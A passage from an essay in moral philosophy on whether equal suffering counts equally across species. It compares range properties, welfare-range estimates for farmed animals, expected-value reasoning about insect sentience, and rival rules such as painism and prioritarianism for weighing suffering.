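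Rawls meant to stop this slide with his range property, which gives equal status to everyone whose sense of justice passes some minimum. Arneson replies with an analogy in which height settles moral status, taller is better, and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. Someone would soon ask why a person of six foot six does not outrank a person of six foot one. Rawls needs a reason to ignore differences above the line, but Arneson finds none in Rawls's book, nor any attempt to say where the line falls. Replacing the line with a band of borderline cases would keep tiny differences from having huge consequences, but it would not explain why differences above the band should count for nothing.

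Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, is more sympathetic to range properties, which everyone within a given range has equally. Someone who lives beside the border is as much a resident as someone in the capital, and adults get one vote each although some vote more wisely than others. Zuolo thinks such ranges are proper when we have reasons to treat unlike cases alike. The reason for equal votes is that nobody could trust a government to grade its own voters. This is a reason not to let officials rank people, but it does not show that there is no ranking.

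Another response is to find a capacity that does not come in degrees. Kantians sometimes propose the capacity to set oneself a goal. Arneson imagines a dim creature that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, and each time the goal is simply to have lunch. The creature has the capacity, but few people would call it a person for that reason. Persons impress us because they choose goals sensibly and weigh complicated reasons, and these abilities do come in degrees.

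The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane thinks sentience could be the all-or-nothing property that the Kantians wanted. He argues that some individuals have interests and others do not, and that having interests is not a matter of degree, so moral worth does not come in degrees either. Zuolo replies by comparing sentience to money. We can ask whether someone has any money, and also how much. Zuolo argues that sentience also comes in degrees because it depends on things that vary, such as the complexity of a nervous system, and is willing to say that a shrimp is less sentient than a mammal.

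Zuolo concludes that Cochrane has only built another range property, with a lower threshold. Even if the border between feeling and not feeling were perfectly sharp, it would follow only that every being that can feel has some claim on us, and those claims could still be unequal.

The suffering principle avoids the problem because it compares only beings' suffering and does not rank the beings themselves. Arneson notes that utilitarianism has this advantage over its rivals, and he came to regard its lack of a robust ideal of human equality as a strength. The drawback is that beings with "fancier interests" may get better treatment, so a genius may be favored over an average person for the same reason that a person is favored over a baboon. This drawback is smaller when only suffering counts, because a genius's toothache is no worse than a plumber's. If one patient really does suffer more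 than another from the same operation, it seems right to give her more morphine.

### Equal lives for unequal beings

Ingmar Persson, whose defence of "reflective empathy" came much later, tried to justify a stronger equality in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* (1993). He grants that beings differ in almost every capacity and asks whether any of them deserves to do better because of it. His argument is short:

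1. Justice requires that everyone's life be as equal as possible in its value to the one who lives it, unless some deserve better lives than others.
2. Nobody deserves a better life than anybody else.
3. So justice requires that everyone's life be as equal as possible in its value to the one who lives it.

He defends the second premise by tracing achievements back to their sources. A surgeon's skill comes from her choices, which come from her character, which comes eventually from genes and an upbringing she did not choose. A chimpanzee is no more responsible for its species than she is for her genes and upbringing. If it is unjust to let a disabled child fare badly because of his disability, it is unjust to let the chimpanzee fare badly because of its species.

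Persson admits that he cannot prove the opening premise, since something other than desert might justify unequal lives. He also sees that making everybody equally miserable would satisfy his principle, so he adds a principle of benevolence, under which we should make lives better. With benevolence added, justice no longer requires us to spend large amounts of resources on raising every ape's life to the human average.

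Persson wanted more than Singer's equal consideration of interests because of cases like one Singer describes. A has lost a leg and is about to lose a toe from the other foot, B is about to lose a leg, and there are only enough medical supplies to treat one of them. Under equal consideration, B gets the supplies, which leaves A further behind. Persson does not insist that this is wrong, but he objects that Singer's principle would favour the better-off being whenever it stood to benefit more, however slightly, and however far ahead it already was.

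In an essay that Arneson discusses, McMahan argues that it is not a misfortune to be born a simple creature. A rhinoceros cannot read Tolstoy or enjoy the opera, and we do not pity it. McMahan concludes that a being is unfortunate only if it does badly compared with what its own highest capacities made possible. Arneson applies this view to a poor young man with little talent and a rich young woman whose exceptional talents have been reduced to ordinary ones by an accident. Her prospects are still much better than his, but she has fallen further below her potential, so McMahan's view implies that she should be compensated at his expense, a result Arneson calls crazy.

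Persson's view has the opposite problem. If we compare lives across species, it implies that nearly every mouse has a complaint of justice against nearly every human, even a mouse that never suffers and merely lives a short, dull life. Persson can reply that benevolence outweighs most of these complaints, but it is hard to believe that the complaints exist at all. His argument does establish the narrower claim that a being's modest endowments are not its fault and so are no reason to let it suffer.

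### Ranking beings by the good they do

A concern with suffering can also lead to a hierarchy of moral status. Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, argues that a consequentialist, who judges everything by its results, should assign status in whatever way leads to the least suffering. On this view, a being's status depends on both its capacity to suffer and how reliably it reduces the suffering of others. Honeybees and mosquitoes may have about the same capacity to feel, but bees pollinate the plants that feed countless animals, while mosquitoes carry disease. If we had to exterminate one, we should spare the bees.

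Braus thinks that humans as a species have much higher moral status than other animals, because human compassion extends to strangers and other species, while other animals rarely help anyone beyond their kin and companions. Individual humans vary much more in status. In an overcrowded lifeboat, he would save a guide dog before a violent psychopath. He thinks someone who causes enough suffering can even have negative status, lower than a stone's, which would justify confining him or, if nothing else would stop him, killing him. By the same test, a future artificial superintelligence would lose status by causing needless suffering, however much it could feel.

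Braus's judgments about the bees and the lifeboat are reasonable, but they do not require a ranking. Under equal consideration of interests, we already count the interests of everyone the mosquitoes would infect and everyone the psychopath would hurt. To test whether status matters apart from these effects, suppose that the psychopath is locked up for life with an abscessed tooth, and that we could give him a painkiller that is free and harms nobody. If his negative status makes his pain count for less, then Braus has given up the claim that equal suffering counts equally. If his pain still counts in full, then "status" only describes how useful a being is to others.

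The same weakness appears in the case of babies and severely disabled people. Braus ranks them above animals because their relatives and other compassionate people would suffer if we didn't rank them higher. Carruthers also argued that babies should be protected because of how their treatment affects others, and that argument is no more convincing here.

### Measuring suffering across species

Equal consideration is difficult to apply because we have to find out when two interests are equal. Zuolo observes that we have no "interestometer", so he argues that equal treatment rests either on coincidence, when two interests happen to weigh the same, or on ignorance, when we cannot tell and presume that they do. In an earlier paper, he called the obstacles to showing that different individuals have equal interests in not suffering "insurmountable". He thinks that where we cannot compare interests,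 we should withhold judgment instead of assuming equality.

Animal scientists have no established way to compare welfare measurements between individuals, according to *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, because the data fit more than one conclusion. If one hen has twice as much stress hormone in her blood as another, she may be twice as distressed, or she may produce more hormone for the same distress.

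Zuolo is right that judgments of equality are often guesses, but the suffering principle seldom requires exact equality. A farmer deciding whether to spend a few pence on anaesthetic before castrating a piglet needs to know only that the piglet's pain is worse than losing the money. The hormone problem also arises between two women in the same maternity ward, and midwives compare such pains every day without an instrument, though roughly and sometimes wrongly.

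Harder choices do require numbers, such as whether a charity should campaign against docking pigs' tails or trimming chickens' beaks, an example from *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*. The best-known estimates are in *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in. The project assumed hedonism, so it treated these states as the most intense pleasure and the most intense suffering. When converting the ranges into moral weights, it also assumed that equal welfare counts equally whoever has it. The estimates therefore cannot be evidence for step 3 of the argument, because the project assumed that step in producing them.

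Nobody can measure intensity directly, so the researchers worked from signs of it. They used theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as guiding decisions or helping an animal learn, to list traits that might go with stronger feelings. One such trait is the ability to stop a response that no longer brings a reward and switch to another. For *The Welfare Range Table*, also by Rethink Priorities, a team that included philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists and a vet reviewed the published research on more than 90 such traits in 11 farmed species. The researchers then built several models that turned the traits into welfare ranges, and ran them many times with randomly drawn inputs to see how widely the results varied. They adjusted the results for how fast each species may experience time and for the chance that it feels nothing.

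The table gives some of the results, with the human range set at 1. The last column comes from *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the 2024 book that grew out of the project.

| Animal | 5th percentile (2023) | Median (2023) | 95th percentile (2023) | Mean (2024 book) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.27 |
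| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.073 |

Much of the ninefold rise in the shrimp estimate comes from comparing a mean with a median. A few very large possible values pull the mean above the median, and *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical note on the earlier estimates, already reported a mean of 0.19 for shrimp.

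A figure of 0.332 means that a chicken's best and worst moments are, very roughly, a third as intense as a human's, not that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities points out that total capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan. An animal that has half a human's range of intensity and lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity of a human who lives for 80.

The spread of the estimates matters more than their middle values. To show how a range is used, Rethink Priorities imagines hens moving from cages, where they are half as badly off as a hen can be, to a barn, where they are a quarter as badly off as a hen can be. If a hen's range were a tenth of ours, each hen would gain the equivalent of 0.025 healthy human years per year, so it would take 40 hens to gain the equivalent of one. With the project's own median for chickens, it would take 12 hens. With the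 5th percentile it would take 2,000, and with the 95th about five. A charity choosing between helping hens and buying malaria nets might decide either way, depending on which estimate it used.

Fischer and his colleagues call their estimates placeholders. They find the 2023 ranking of bees above salmon implausible, but kept it because they had no principled way to correct it. They are more confident of broader claims. For example, assuming the animals are sentient, they give a probability of 0.65 that humans and the farmed vertebrates they studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other. In *New Open Access Book*, which introduces the book he edited, Fischer still stands by the main result that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours.

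The weakest step is inferring how intensely an animal feels from its traits. An animal that learns quickly may not feel more pain. One might argue the reverse, that a slow learner needs more intense pain to learn anything. Rethink Priorities says that it has no independent way to check its estimates, so no amount of research on traits can settle this. The project does show how little evidence supports the common assumption that pigs feel pain much less intensely than we do. Anyone who is sure that a pig's capacity to suffer is a thousandth of a human's also needs to give a reason.

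### Which beings feel at all

For some animals, the main doubt is whether they suffer at all. In 2021, researchers at the London School of Economics reviewed 300 studies for the British government. They rated the evidence for sentience as very strong in octopuses, strong in most crabs, and substantial but "not strong" in lobsters. They also recommended an end to boiling lobsters alive. Sentience is more doubtful in insects. They react to damage and learn in complicated ways, but the biologist Shelley Adamo has pointed out that simple mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, even in robots.

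Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on animals of uncertain sentience, distinguishes three policies for such cases:

- Treat a being as though it feels nothing until someone shows that it does.
- Take precautions, and treat it as sentient whenever there is real doubt.
- Multiply the probability that it is sentient by the weight its interests would have if it were, and give them the result.

A cook who drops a live lobster into boiling water because "nobody has proved it can feel" is treating animals as unable to suffer until proven otherwise. If the cook is wrong, the lobster bears all the harm, so this policy isn't neutral. Precaution works well when protecting the animal is easy. Stunning the lobster first, for example, takes little trouble and might prevent minutes of agony. Precaution works less well for insects, because a driver who treated every midge as certainly sentient could hardly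 use the road in summer.

Sebo favours the third policy, the expected-value approach. It weights each being by the probability that it is sentient, so a midge with a one per cent chance of feeling anything gets a hundredth of the weight it would get if it were certainly sentient. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting that probability below one per cent for the invertebrates it studied, or below 30 per cent for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon. These floors are judgments rather than measurements, but someone who put the chance for pigs at one in a million would be claiming to know far more about consciousness than anybody does.

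### Ten billion billion insects

Small weights become large when there are enough beings to multiply them by. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong show how this works in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), a critical review of three books, one of them by Sebo and another by Birch. They combine an ethical premise with a scientific one:

- The moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.
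- Many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity.

There are about 10^19 insects. If each counts for a millionth of a human, they come to 10^13 human equivalents, more than a thousand times the human population. If we also assume only a one per cent chance that insects feel anything, the expected total is 10^11, still about twelve times the number of people alive. The welfare of insects might then be our most urgent moral concern. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that all three books bring readers close to such conclusions but stop short of drawing them, and they leave open whether we should accept the result or conclude that one of the premises is false.

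Making the scientific premise a little more cautious will not help, because insects collectively outweigh us unless each one's capacity to suffer is below about a billionth of a human's. The technical note on welfare ranges gives a median of about 0.23 for ants, apparently before any discount for the chance that ants feel nothing. Even if intensity is proportional to the number of neurons, the figure for an animal like a shrimp is roughly a millionth. If intensity instead falls with the square of the number of neurons, 10^19 such animals would come to only ten million human equivalents and would no longer outweigh us. Nobody knows which of these rules is right, if any. The other way to reject the premise is to be very sure that insects feel nothing.

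A different reply to the ethical premise is that it concerns the capacity to suffer, whereas the suffering principle concerns suffering itself. A beetle that could suffer but is comfortable under its log has no suffering to relieve. So a person can hold that equal suffering counts equally without agreeing that concern should depend on capacity. This distinction makes less practical difference than one might hope, because most insects die young, and if they feel anything, many of them presumably suffer as they die.

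A more direct way to reject the ethical premise is to say that an insect's suffering counts for less than an equal amount of human suffering. Rethink Priorities calls this view hierarchicalism and thinks it very hard to defend, citing the deep problems reviewers found in its most systematic defence. Others accept the argument's conclusion. Sebo seems ambivalent, but he expects morality to become stranger as we recognise how large and varied the community of moral patients is. He softens the conclusion's practical effect by arguing that wild insects probably suffer immensely and will need human help, which is a reason to keep humans around.

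Schwitzgebel tests the expected-value approach with an example from a novel, in which an inventor breeds "yayflies", gnats that spend their few hours of adult life in ecstasy. He assumes that they have a one in a thousand chance of being sentient and that, if they are, each feels a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. He also supposes that the resources needed to keep one person alive could produce a hundred million of them a day for a hundred thousand days. Their expected pleasure would then equal that of ten thousand human lifetimes (Schwitzgebel gives the total as a thousand, but the error does not affect his point). He suggests that if it seems wrong to prefer the flies to the person, classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

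Both calculations also depend on adding suffering across individuals, a step that is not in either stated premise. A person could agree that each hungry gnat gives her a faint reason to help, just as strong as the one an equally faint human discomfort would give her, and still deny that any number of such reasons could outweigh one woman's kidney stone.

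## What does equal concern for suffering tell us to do?

People who fully accept the suffering principle agree that it doesn't matter whose suffering it is. They still disagree about what to do, because the principle leaves open whether many small sufferings can outweigh one great one and whether pleasure also counts.

Suppose a charity can afford only one of three projects:

- Project A frees one person from 100 units of suffering.
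- Project B frees 30 people from 4 units each, which is 120 in total.
- Project C gives 10 people who are not suffering 15 units of pleasure each, which is 150 in total.

Suppose the charity can measure these amounts exactly, although in reality nobody can. Suppose also that one unit of pleasure is just enough to make a person willing to accept one unit of suffering in their own life. The beneficiaries could be people or pigs, because the units already account for how intensely each can feel. Here is how the projects score on four rules.

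| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Suffering relieved plus pleasure added, totalled over everyone | 100 | 120 | 150 | C |
| Minimising total suffering | Suffering relieved, totalled over everyone | 100 | 120 | 0 | B |
| Painism | Suffering relieved in the worst sufferer the project helps | 100 | 4 | 0 | A |
| Priority by squares | Each person's suffering multiplied by itself, then totalled | 10,000 | 480 | 0 | A, until B would help more than 625 people |

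All four rules are impartial. If the person in A swapped places with one of the people in B, none of the scores would change. So the suffering principle gives us no reason to prefer one rule to another.

### Adding everything up

Classical utilitarians choose C because it does the most good in total. Nearly everyone agrees that self-interest requires a person to weigh harms and benefits across time. A woman goes to the dentist, for example, because an unpleasant hour now will spare her a worse one later. Utilitarians weigh harms and benefits across different people's lives in the same way. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes the usual complaint that the two cases are not alike. The woman who endures the dentist's chair also gets the benefit, but the sufferer in A gets nothing in return for the pleasure of the ten people in C.

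Singer took the word "speciesism" from the British psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined it in 1970. In *Speciesism and Painism*, Ryder objects to adding up pains and pleasures across individuals, because nobody experiences the total. He adds that utilitarians would have to let a gang of sadists torture a victim if the sadists' combined pleasure exceeded the victim's pain.

Leuven and Višak (2012), in *Ryder's Painism and His Criticism of Utilitarianism*, reply that utilitarians can agree that all pain belongs to some individual and that nobody feels a total. Utilitarians claim only that we can compare outcomes by how much suffering and pleasure each contains. This seems right, since a country's total rainfall can be higher one year than the next even though no single field receives all of it. So totals can be meaningful even if nobody feels them, but this doesn't settle whether they should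 guide us.

On cruel entertainments, Leuven and Višak say that utilitarians would approve only if nothing else could produce as much welfare, and they doubt that watching cruelty makes people happier. That answer works for the sadists, but not for project C, which involves no cruelty. In C, ten comfortable people have a wonderful time while somebody else stays in agony. A utilitarian can point out that 15 units is not trivial, since each of the ten would accept about a seventh of that agony to get it. This makes C less outrageous, but most people would probably still choose A.

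### Counting only suffering

Someone who thinks comfortable people's pleasure gives the charity no reason to act while others suffer will ignore C and choose B. Philosophers call this view negative utilitarianism. Karl Popper gave its best-known early statement in 1945, when he suggested aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness.

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart replied that negative utilitarianism would give a ruler a duty to use a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly, because nobody would be left to suffer and the lost happiness would not count. A negative utilitarian can answer that no real weapon would be painless, or can add a rule against killing. These answers deal with the ruler but not with a natural disaster. If a burst of radiation from space killed every sentient being in its sleep, nobody would have broken a rule,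 and a negative utilitarian would still have to call it the best thing that could have happened.

Negative utilitarians also share a problem with classical utilitarians. Both add suffering across individuals, so 26 people with 4 units each outweigh the person in A, and so do 1,001 people with a tenth of a unit each. If a tenth of a unit is a brief itch, then on both views the charity should cure 1,001 people's itches before it relieves one person's agony.

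### Refusing to add across individuals

Ryder proposed painism in 1990 to avoid results of this kind. By "pain" he means suffering of every kind. He adds up pain within one individual's life, roughly by multiplying its intensity by its duration, but never across individuals. He thinks the number of sufferers in a disaster does not matter morally, and that we should measure how bad the disaster is by the pain of the person who suffers most, whom he calls the Maximum Sufferer. So he would choose A even if B helped a million people.

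He does not mean that everyone else should be ignored. A painist nurse at the scene of an accident first gives painkillers to people in agony and helps those whose lives are in danger. She then treats the rest in order of how much they are suffering.

Leuven and Višak test painism with three cases:

- You can save one person from a broken leg or a million people from a broken arm each. If a broken leg is slightly worse, Ryder must choose the leg.
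- Everyone in a population has a life that is neither good nor bad. Causing one person a brief, mild pain would make everyone else's life blissful. Ryder must refuse, because he holds that one individual's pleasure never justifies another's pain.
- One boat is sinking with one person aboard, and another with ten. Ryder has no reason to save the ten.

Ryder has a better answer about the boats than Leuven and Višak allow. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe a rule that economists call leximin. It compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then, if those two are equally badly off, the second worst-off, and so on. Ryder's nurse already works in much the same way. Whichever boat we save, the worst-off person drowns, but the second worst-off person survives only if we save the ten. So we should save the ten, and we can conclude this without adding anything up.

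Leximin does not help with the broken bones, because the broken leg is worse than any one of the broken arms. Ryder still rejected totals in *Painism Defended* (2015), where he replied to several critics, so he would presumably accept this verdict. Few other people would, because a broken arm is nearly as bad as a broken leg.

Adding pain within a single life also raises a difficulty. Suppose a man has an ache of 4 units an hour for 30 hours, and a woman is in agony at 100 units for one hour. By Ryder's formula, the man's pain comes to 120 and the woman's to 100, so we should help him first. But if 30 different people each had the same ache for an hour, Ryder would help the woman first. The hours of aching are the same in both cases, and nobody feels all 30 at once in either. Ryder calls his formula approximate, but to keep any version of it, he must hold that it matters a great deal whether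 one person has all 30 aches. Śāntideva and Parfit gave reasons to doubt that it does.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Some philosophers still add up everyone's well-being but give more weight to people who are badly off. Adler and Norheim trace most of the debate to a 1991 lecture by Parfit, who argued that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." Philosophers now call this view prioritarianism. Prioritarians put each person's well-being through a function that always rises but becomes less steep as well-being increases, and then add up the results. A gain near the bottom therefore adds more to the total than an equal gain near the top.

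The rule in the table does this by squaring each person's suffering. Reducing one person's suffering from 100 units to 96 lowers the total by 784, while reducing another's from 4 units to 0 lowers it by only 16. Both people get 4 units of relief, but the first person's relief counts 49 times as much. The rule is still compatible with the suffering principle, because two people who are both at 100 count the same.

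Squaring is only one choice. Suppose we instead measure everyone's well-being upwards from the state of the person in A. That person would go from 0 to 100, the people in B from 96 to 100, and those in C from 100 to 115. If we take the square root of each level and add up the gains, A scores 10, C about 7.2 and B about 6.1. The charity should still choose A, but 50 people in B would now outweigh it, instead of 626. C also comes ahead of B, because this method gives pleasure some weight.

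Adler and Norheim regard this flexibility as an advantage. A prioritarian can choose any degree of priority, from almost none, as in utilitarianism, to nearly the absolute priority of leximin. They discuss a case of Nagel's in which a family must move either to a city, where a sick child could get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's numerical version, the healthy child is at 20 and the sick child at 10 in the city, and they are at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The total is higher in the suburb, at 34 compared with 30. Parents who choose the city because the sick child is worse off may be prioritarians, but they can't be adding the square roots of the children's levels, since that sum is also higher in the suburb. They must give the worse-off child more priority than square roots do, and nothing about suffering itself determines how much more.

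In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, the philosopher Michael Otsuka challenges prioritarianism, the view that an equal improvement matters less the better off a person already is. He and Alex Voorhoeve have also argued that prioritarians go wrong when only one person's interests are at stake. Suppose a woman has a disease with two forms. She has a 4 per cent chance of the severe form, which would cause her 100 units of suffering, and a 96 per cent chance of the mild form, which would cause 5. Her doctor must prescribe one of two pills before the form is known, and each pill cures only one form. The pill for the severe form spares her 4 units on average and the pill for the mild form spares her 4.8, so for her own sake the doctor should choose the second. But a doctor who squares the suffering before averaging gets 400 for the first pill and 24 for the second, and so prescribes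 the pill that does her less good on average.

Many patients would want the first pill, perhaps because agony is far more than 20 times as bad as mild discomfort. If so, the units were wrong, and with corrected units, adding up suffering might favour both the first pill and project A. Some of the appeal of giving priority to the worse off may therefore come from underestimating how bad the worst suffering is.

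### Does happiness count as much as suffering?

Someone might count pleasure but give it less weight than suffering. With the numbers in the table, C beats B only if a unit of pleasure counts for more than four fifths as much as a unit of suffering, and C beats A only if it counts for more than two thirds as much.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, denies that enough happiness can always outweigh a given suffering. He says that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick never argued for this assumption, although people now treat it as part of utilitarianism. In one of his examples, two children can either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride, the other would find it very unpleasant, and both will be fine without it. Vinding thinks common sense favors sparing the child who would hate it, and that many people would say the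 same however many eager children there were.

That may be true of a terrified child. But parents often take a reluctant boy to his sister's birthday party, and nobody thinks it wrong that he is bored so that she can enjoy herself. So most people accept that one person's happiness can outweigh another's suffering, at least when the suffering is mild. In the roller coaster case, people may also be objecting to forcing a child onto the ride rather than to the balance of pleasure and pain.

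Vinding's main concern is extreme suffering. In 1973 a gas explosion killed Dax Cowart's father and burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated him against his will for ten months, during which he tried several times to kill himself. He later became a lawyer, married and considered his life happy, but still wished he had been allowed to die. He thought no happiness could make up for what he had gone through. Vinding refuses to say Cowart was wrong. He would put preventing suffering that the sufferers consider beyond compensation above everything else, including preventing any amount of other suffering.

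Cowart's case is powerful because he never changed his mind, but other people do. A woman in labour may be certain for a minute that nothing could be worth the pain, and an hour later, holding her son, be certain that he was worth it. Vinding accepts that judgements made in great agony and in great joy can conflict, and says that we should side with whoever is suffering most, even if the suffering lasts only a moment. For the mother, that means favouring her judgement during that one minute over her later view of the whole experience. Giving the worst suffering total priority is also hard to live by. Every drive to the beach carries a tiny risk of someone burning to death in a crash, and under total priority no amount of enjoyment could justify that risk.

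Ingmar Persson thinks we are mistaken to feel that suffering in itself counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, and he offers an evolutionary explanation for the feeling. According to Marshall, Persson argues that pain is often a sign that we may permanently lose some vital capacity, whereas pleasure is almost never a sign of an equally large permanent gain. A broken leg may leave a hunter lame for life, but a good meal gives him no comparable lasting benefit. Natural selection may therefore have made our compassion more sensitive to pain than to pleasure. Persson accepts a weaker rule of thumb that favours relieving pain, because pain so often comes with a threat of lasting harm.

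The explanation is plausible, but it does not show whether C is the right choice, because there is another reason to resist C. By definition, people would accept 15 units of suffering for 15 units of pleasure in their own lives, but the exchange troubles us when one person suffers and another gets the pleasure. Someone could therefore agree with Persson that happiness counts as much as suffering and still refuse C because the person in A gains nothing from it.

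### Is painless killing wrong?

A farmer's hens live well, and one night he kills one in her sleep. She feels nothing, and the others do not notice. Someone who counts only suffering has no objection on her behalf. Ryder says that even a painless death matters because of the pain it causes relatives and friends, but that reason doesn't apply to a hermit whom no one would mourn. Leuven and Višak report that he also rejects painless killing when the pleasure the victim loses outweighs the pain she is spared. This objection covers the hermit, but only by counting pleasure as well as suffering.

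*Peter Singer's Animal Ethics* (Allegri, 2025) recounts how Singer has changed his mind more than once about why killing is wrong. He began as a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible. On this view, killing someone who is aware of having a future is a grave wrong, even if it is painless and secret, because it frustrates nearly everything that person wants. A being with no sense of the future has no such wishes, but Singer still thought that killing it could be wrong because it would lose the pleasures ahead of it. By 2011 he had accepted that this reasoning implies that pleasure is valuable whether or not anybody prefers it.

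But if lost pleasure is what makes killing a hen wrong, new pleasure might make up for it. Suppose that the farmer has ten hens, each with a welfare of 10. He eats three of them and raises three more that live equally well. Total welfare is 100 before and after. Whether the new hens make up for the dead ones depends on whose welfare we count. On what Singer calls the prior existence view, we count only beings that already exist or will exist whatever we do, so they do not. On the total view, we count everyone who would exist, so they do. His position changed over the years:

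- In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he took the prior existence view, which let him dismiss Leslie Stephen's argument that pigs benefit from people's taste for pork because they would otherwise never be born.
- In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979) he applied the prior existence view to self-aware beings and the total view to the rest.
- From the second edition (1993) he took the total view throughout, but argued that self-aware beings are still not replaceable, because creating a new being with satisfied wishes does not satisfy the wishes of the one who died.

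One reason to give up the prior existence view was the case of a couple who know that any child they conceive will have a short life full of suffering. The child will exist only if they conceive it, so on that view its suffering gives them no reason not to.

The argument about replacement does not justify producing most of the eggs and meat people buy. Singer thinks bringing a hen into a factory farm does her great harm, so replacing her repeats the harm. He also now accepts that chickens may have a sense of the future. Researchers have trained chickens to ignore a button that gives a little food at once and wait 22 seconds for a larger amount.

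### Is it good to create happy beings?

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be short and filled with intense pain, but not wrong to decline to create a happy child. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Earl 2017) starts from these two beliefs, which are hard to explain together. As Singer asked, if the pleasure a possible child would feel is no reason to have the child, why is the pain it would feel a reason not to?

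On the total view, pleasure and pain both count, so creating ten happy beings with 15 units of pleasure each would be as good as project C, and a couple who could raise another happy child would have some moral reason to do so. On the negative utilitarian view, only the pain counts. This explains the pair of beliefs, but it also implies that it would be better not to have any child who will ever have a toothache, unless the child will prevent more suffering than it bears.

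Preference utilitarians can reach the same conclusion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that person's cannot outweigh it too. Singer replied that there is nothing good about creating a preference in order to satisfy it. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compared a new preference to a debt, and satisfying the preference only repays it. But nobody satisfies all their preferences, so on this view every new life ends in debt, and a universe without sentient beings would be better than one full of happy people. The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts that it is better never to have been born. Singer does not, so he added values that do not depend on preferences, such as pleasure, love and knowledge. He admits his theory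 no longer has a rule for cases where the two kinds of value conflict.

The belief that we have no reason to create happy people also leads to a puzzle. Compare three options: no child, a child with a welfare of 10, and the same child with a welfare of 20. The child is better off at 20 than at 10. If creating the child at 20 is no better than creating nobody, then creating the child at 10 must be worse than creating nobody, even though a life at 10 is happy. We can avoid this conclusion by denying that a happy life and no life are comparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. This is consistent, but it gives less guidance to anyone deciding whether to have children.

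*It's Good To Create Happy People* argues that the case against the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, is about as good as the case against any view in philosophy. That is too strong, since the puzzle has a consistent answer, but the question has large consequences. The essay notes that the future might hold very large populations for billions of years. On the total view, human extinction would then be an immense loss because all those happy lives would never exist, in addition to the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

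*Radical empathy*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the asymmetry differently, by asking what each being would care about. If we create a miserable being, it will wish that we hadn't, but if we don't create a happy one, nobody exists who wishes that we had. So the misery in a possible life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness in a possible life is not a reason to create it. The sequence concludes that preventing extinction should have a lower priority than the total view gives it.

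### Suffering, or what the sufferer cares about

*Radical empathy* also challenges an assumption shared by all four rules in the table, that only suffering matters. Suppose a farmer takes a calf from its mother and the cow is badly distressed. A vet could give her a drug that ends the distress, or the farmer could bring the calf back. If only suffering matters, the two are equally good, at least for the cow. But the cow is distressed about her calf, not her own feelings. According to the sequence, almost every ethical view misses a lot of what we care about. It recommends what it calls object views, on which we should care about the things that others care about. On such a view, the farmer should bring the calf back.

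This fits what empathy is. Someone who really imagines the cow's distress will want the calf back too, because the distress is about the missing calf. Often, relieving suffering and giving the sufferer what they want are the same thing. One of Nagel's burn patients wants his pain to stop, so a painkiller gives him what he wants. But a mother mourning her son may not want a pill that makes her stop minding, and the sequence accepts that suffering is not always bad.

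If we care only about people's feelings, we may change them just to make them feel better. *Radical empathy* argues that if we directly maximise most measures of someone's welfare, we could end up replacing nearly everything they care about, against their wishes but for their sake. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* illustrates this with Arneson's thought experiment about taking a pill that would change what he wants, so that he might get satisfaction from mindless work and watching television. Rawls rejected theories that recommend such a pill because he thought they treat people as "bare persons" who would abandon any loyalty for a more satisfying life.

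Object views have their own problems. Ryder's sadists care about hurting their victim, so if we give weight to everything anyone cares about, we must give weight to that too, even if the victim's wishes outweigh it. The sequence also suggests that drug-induced pleasure and displeasure may not matter in themselves if they are not about anything. Suppose a researcher injects a mouse with a drug that makes everything feel awful. The feeling is not about anything, and the mouse may be unable to form a wish about its own state. It would be callous to conclude that we have no reason to give it the antidote. On the suffering principle, we have a reason simply because the mouse feels awful.

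So it seems that both suffering and what the sufferer cares about can give us reasons, and that these reasons sometimes conflict. Suppose project A is a drug that would remove 100 units of a widow's grief, and she refuses it, fully understanding what it would do, because she does not want to stop missing her husband. A painist and a prioritarian would both have to decide whether relieving her 100 units still comes first.

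## Does the badness of suffering yield duties, rights and limits on what may be done?

Suppose the widow who refuses the drug has a son who cannot bear to watch her grieve, so he stirs the drug into her tea. He has removed 100 units of suffering, yet most people would say he wronged her, even if they thought she was foolish to refuse. That is a claim about what he may do to her, and no way of scoring outcomes by the suffering in them includes such a claim.

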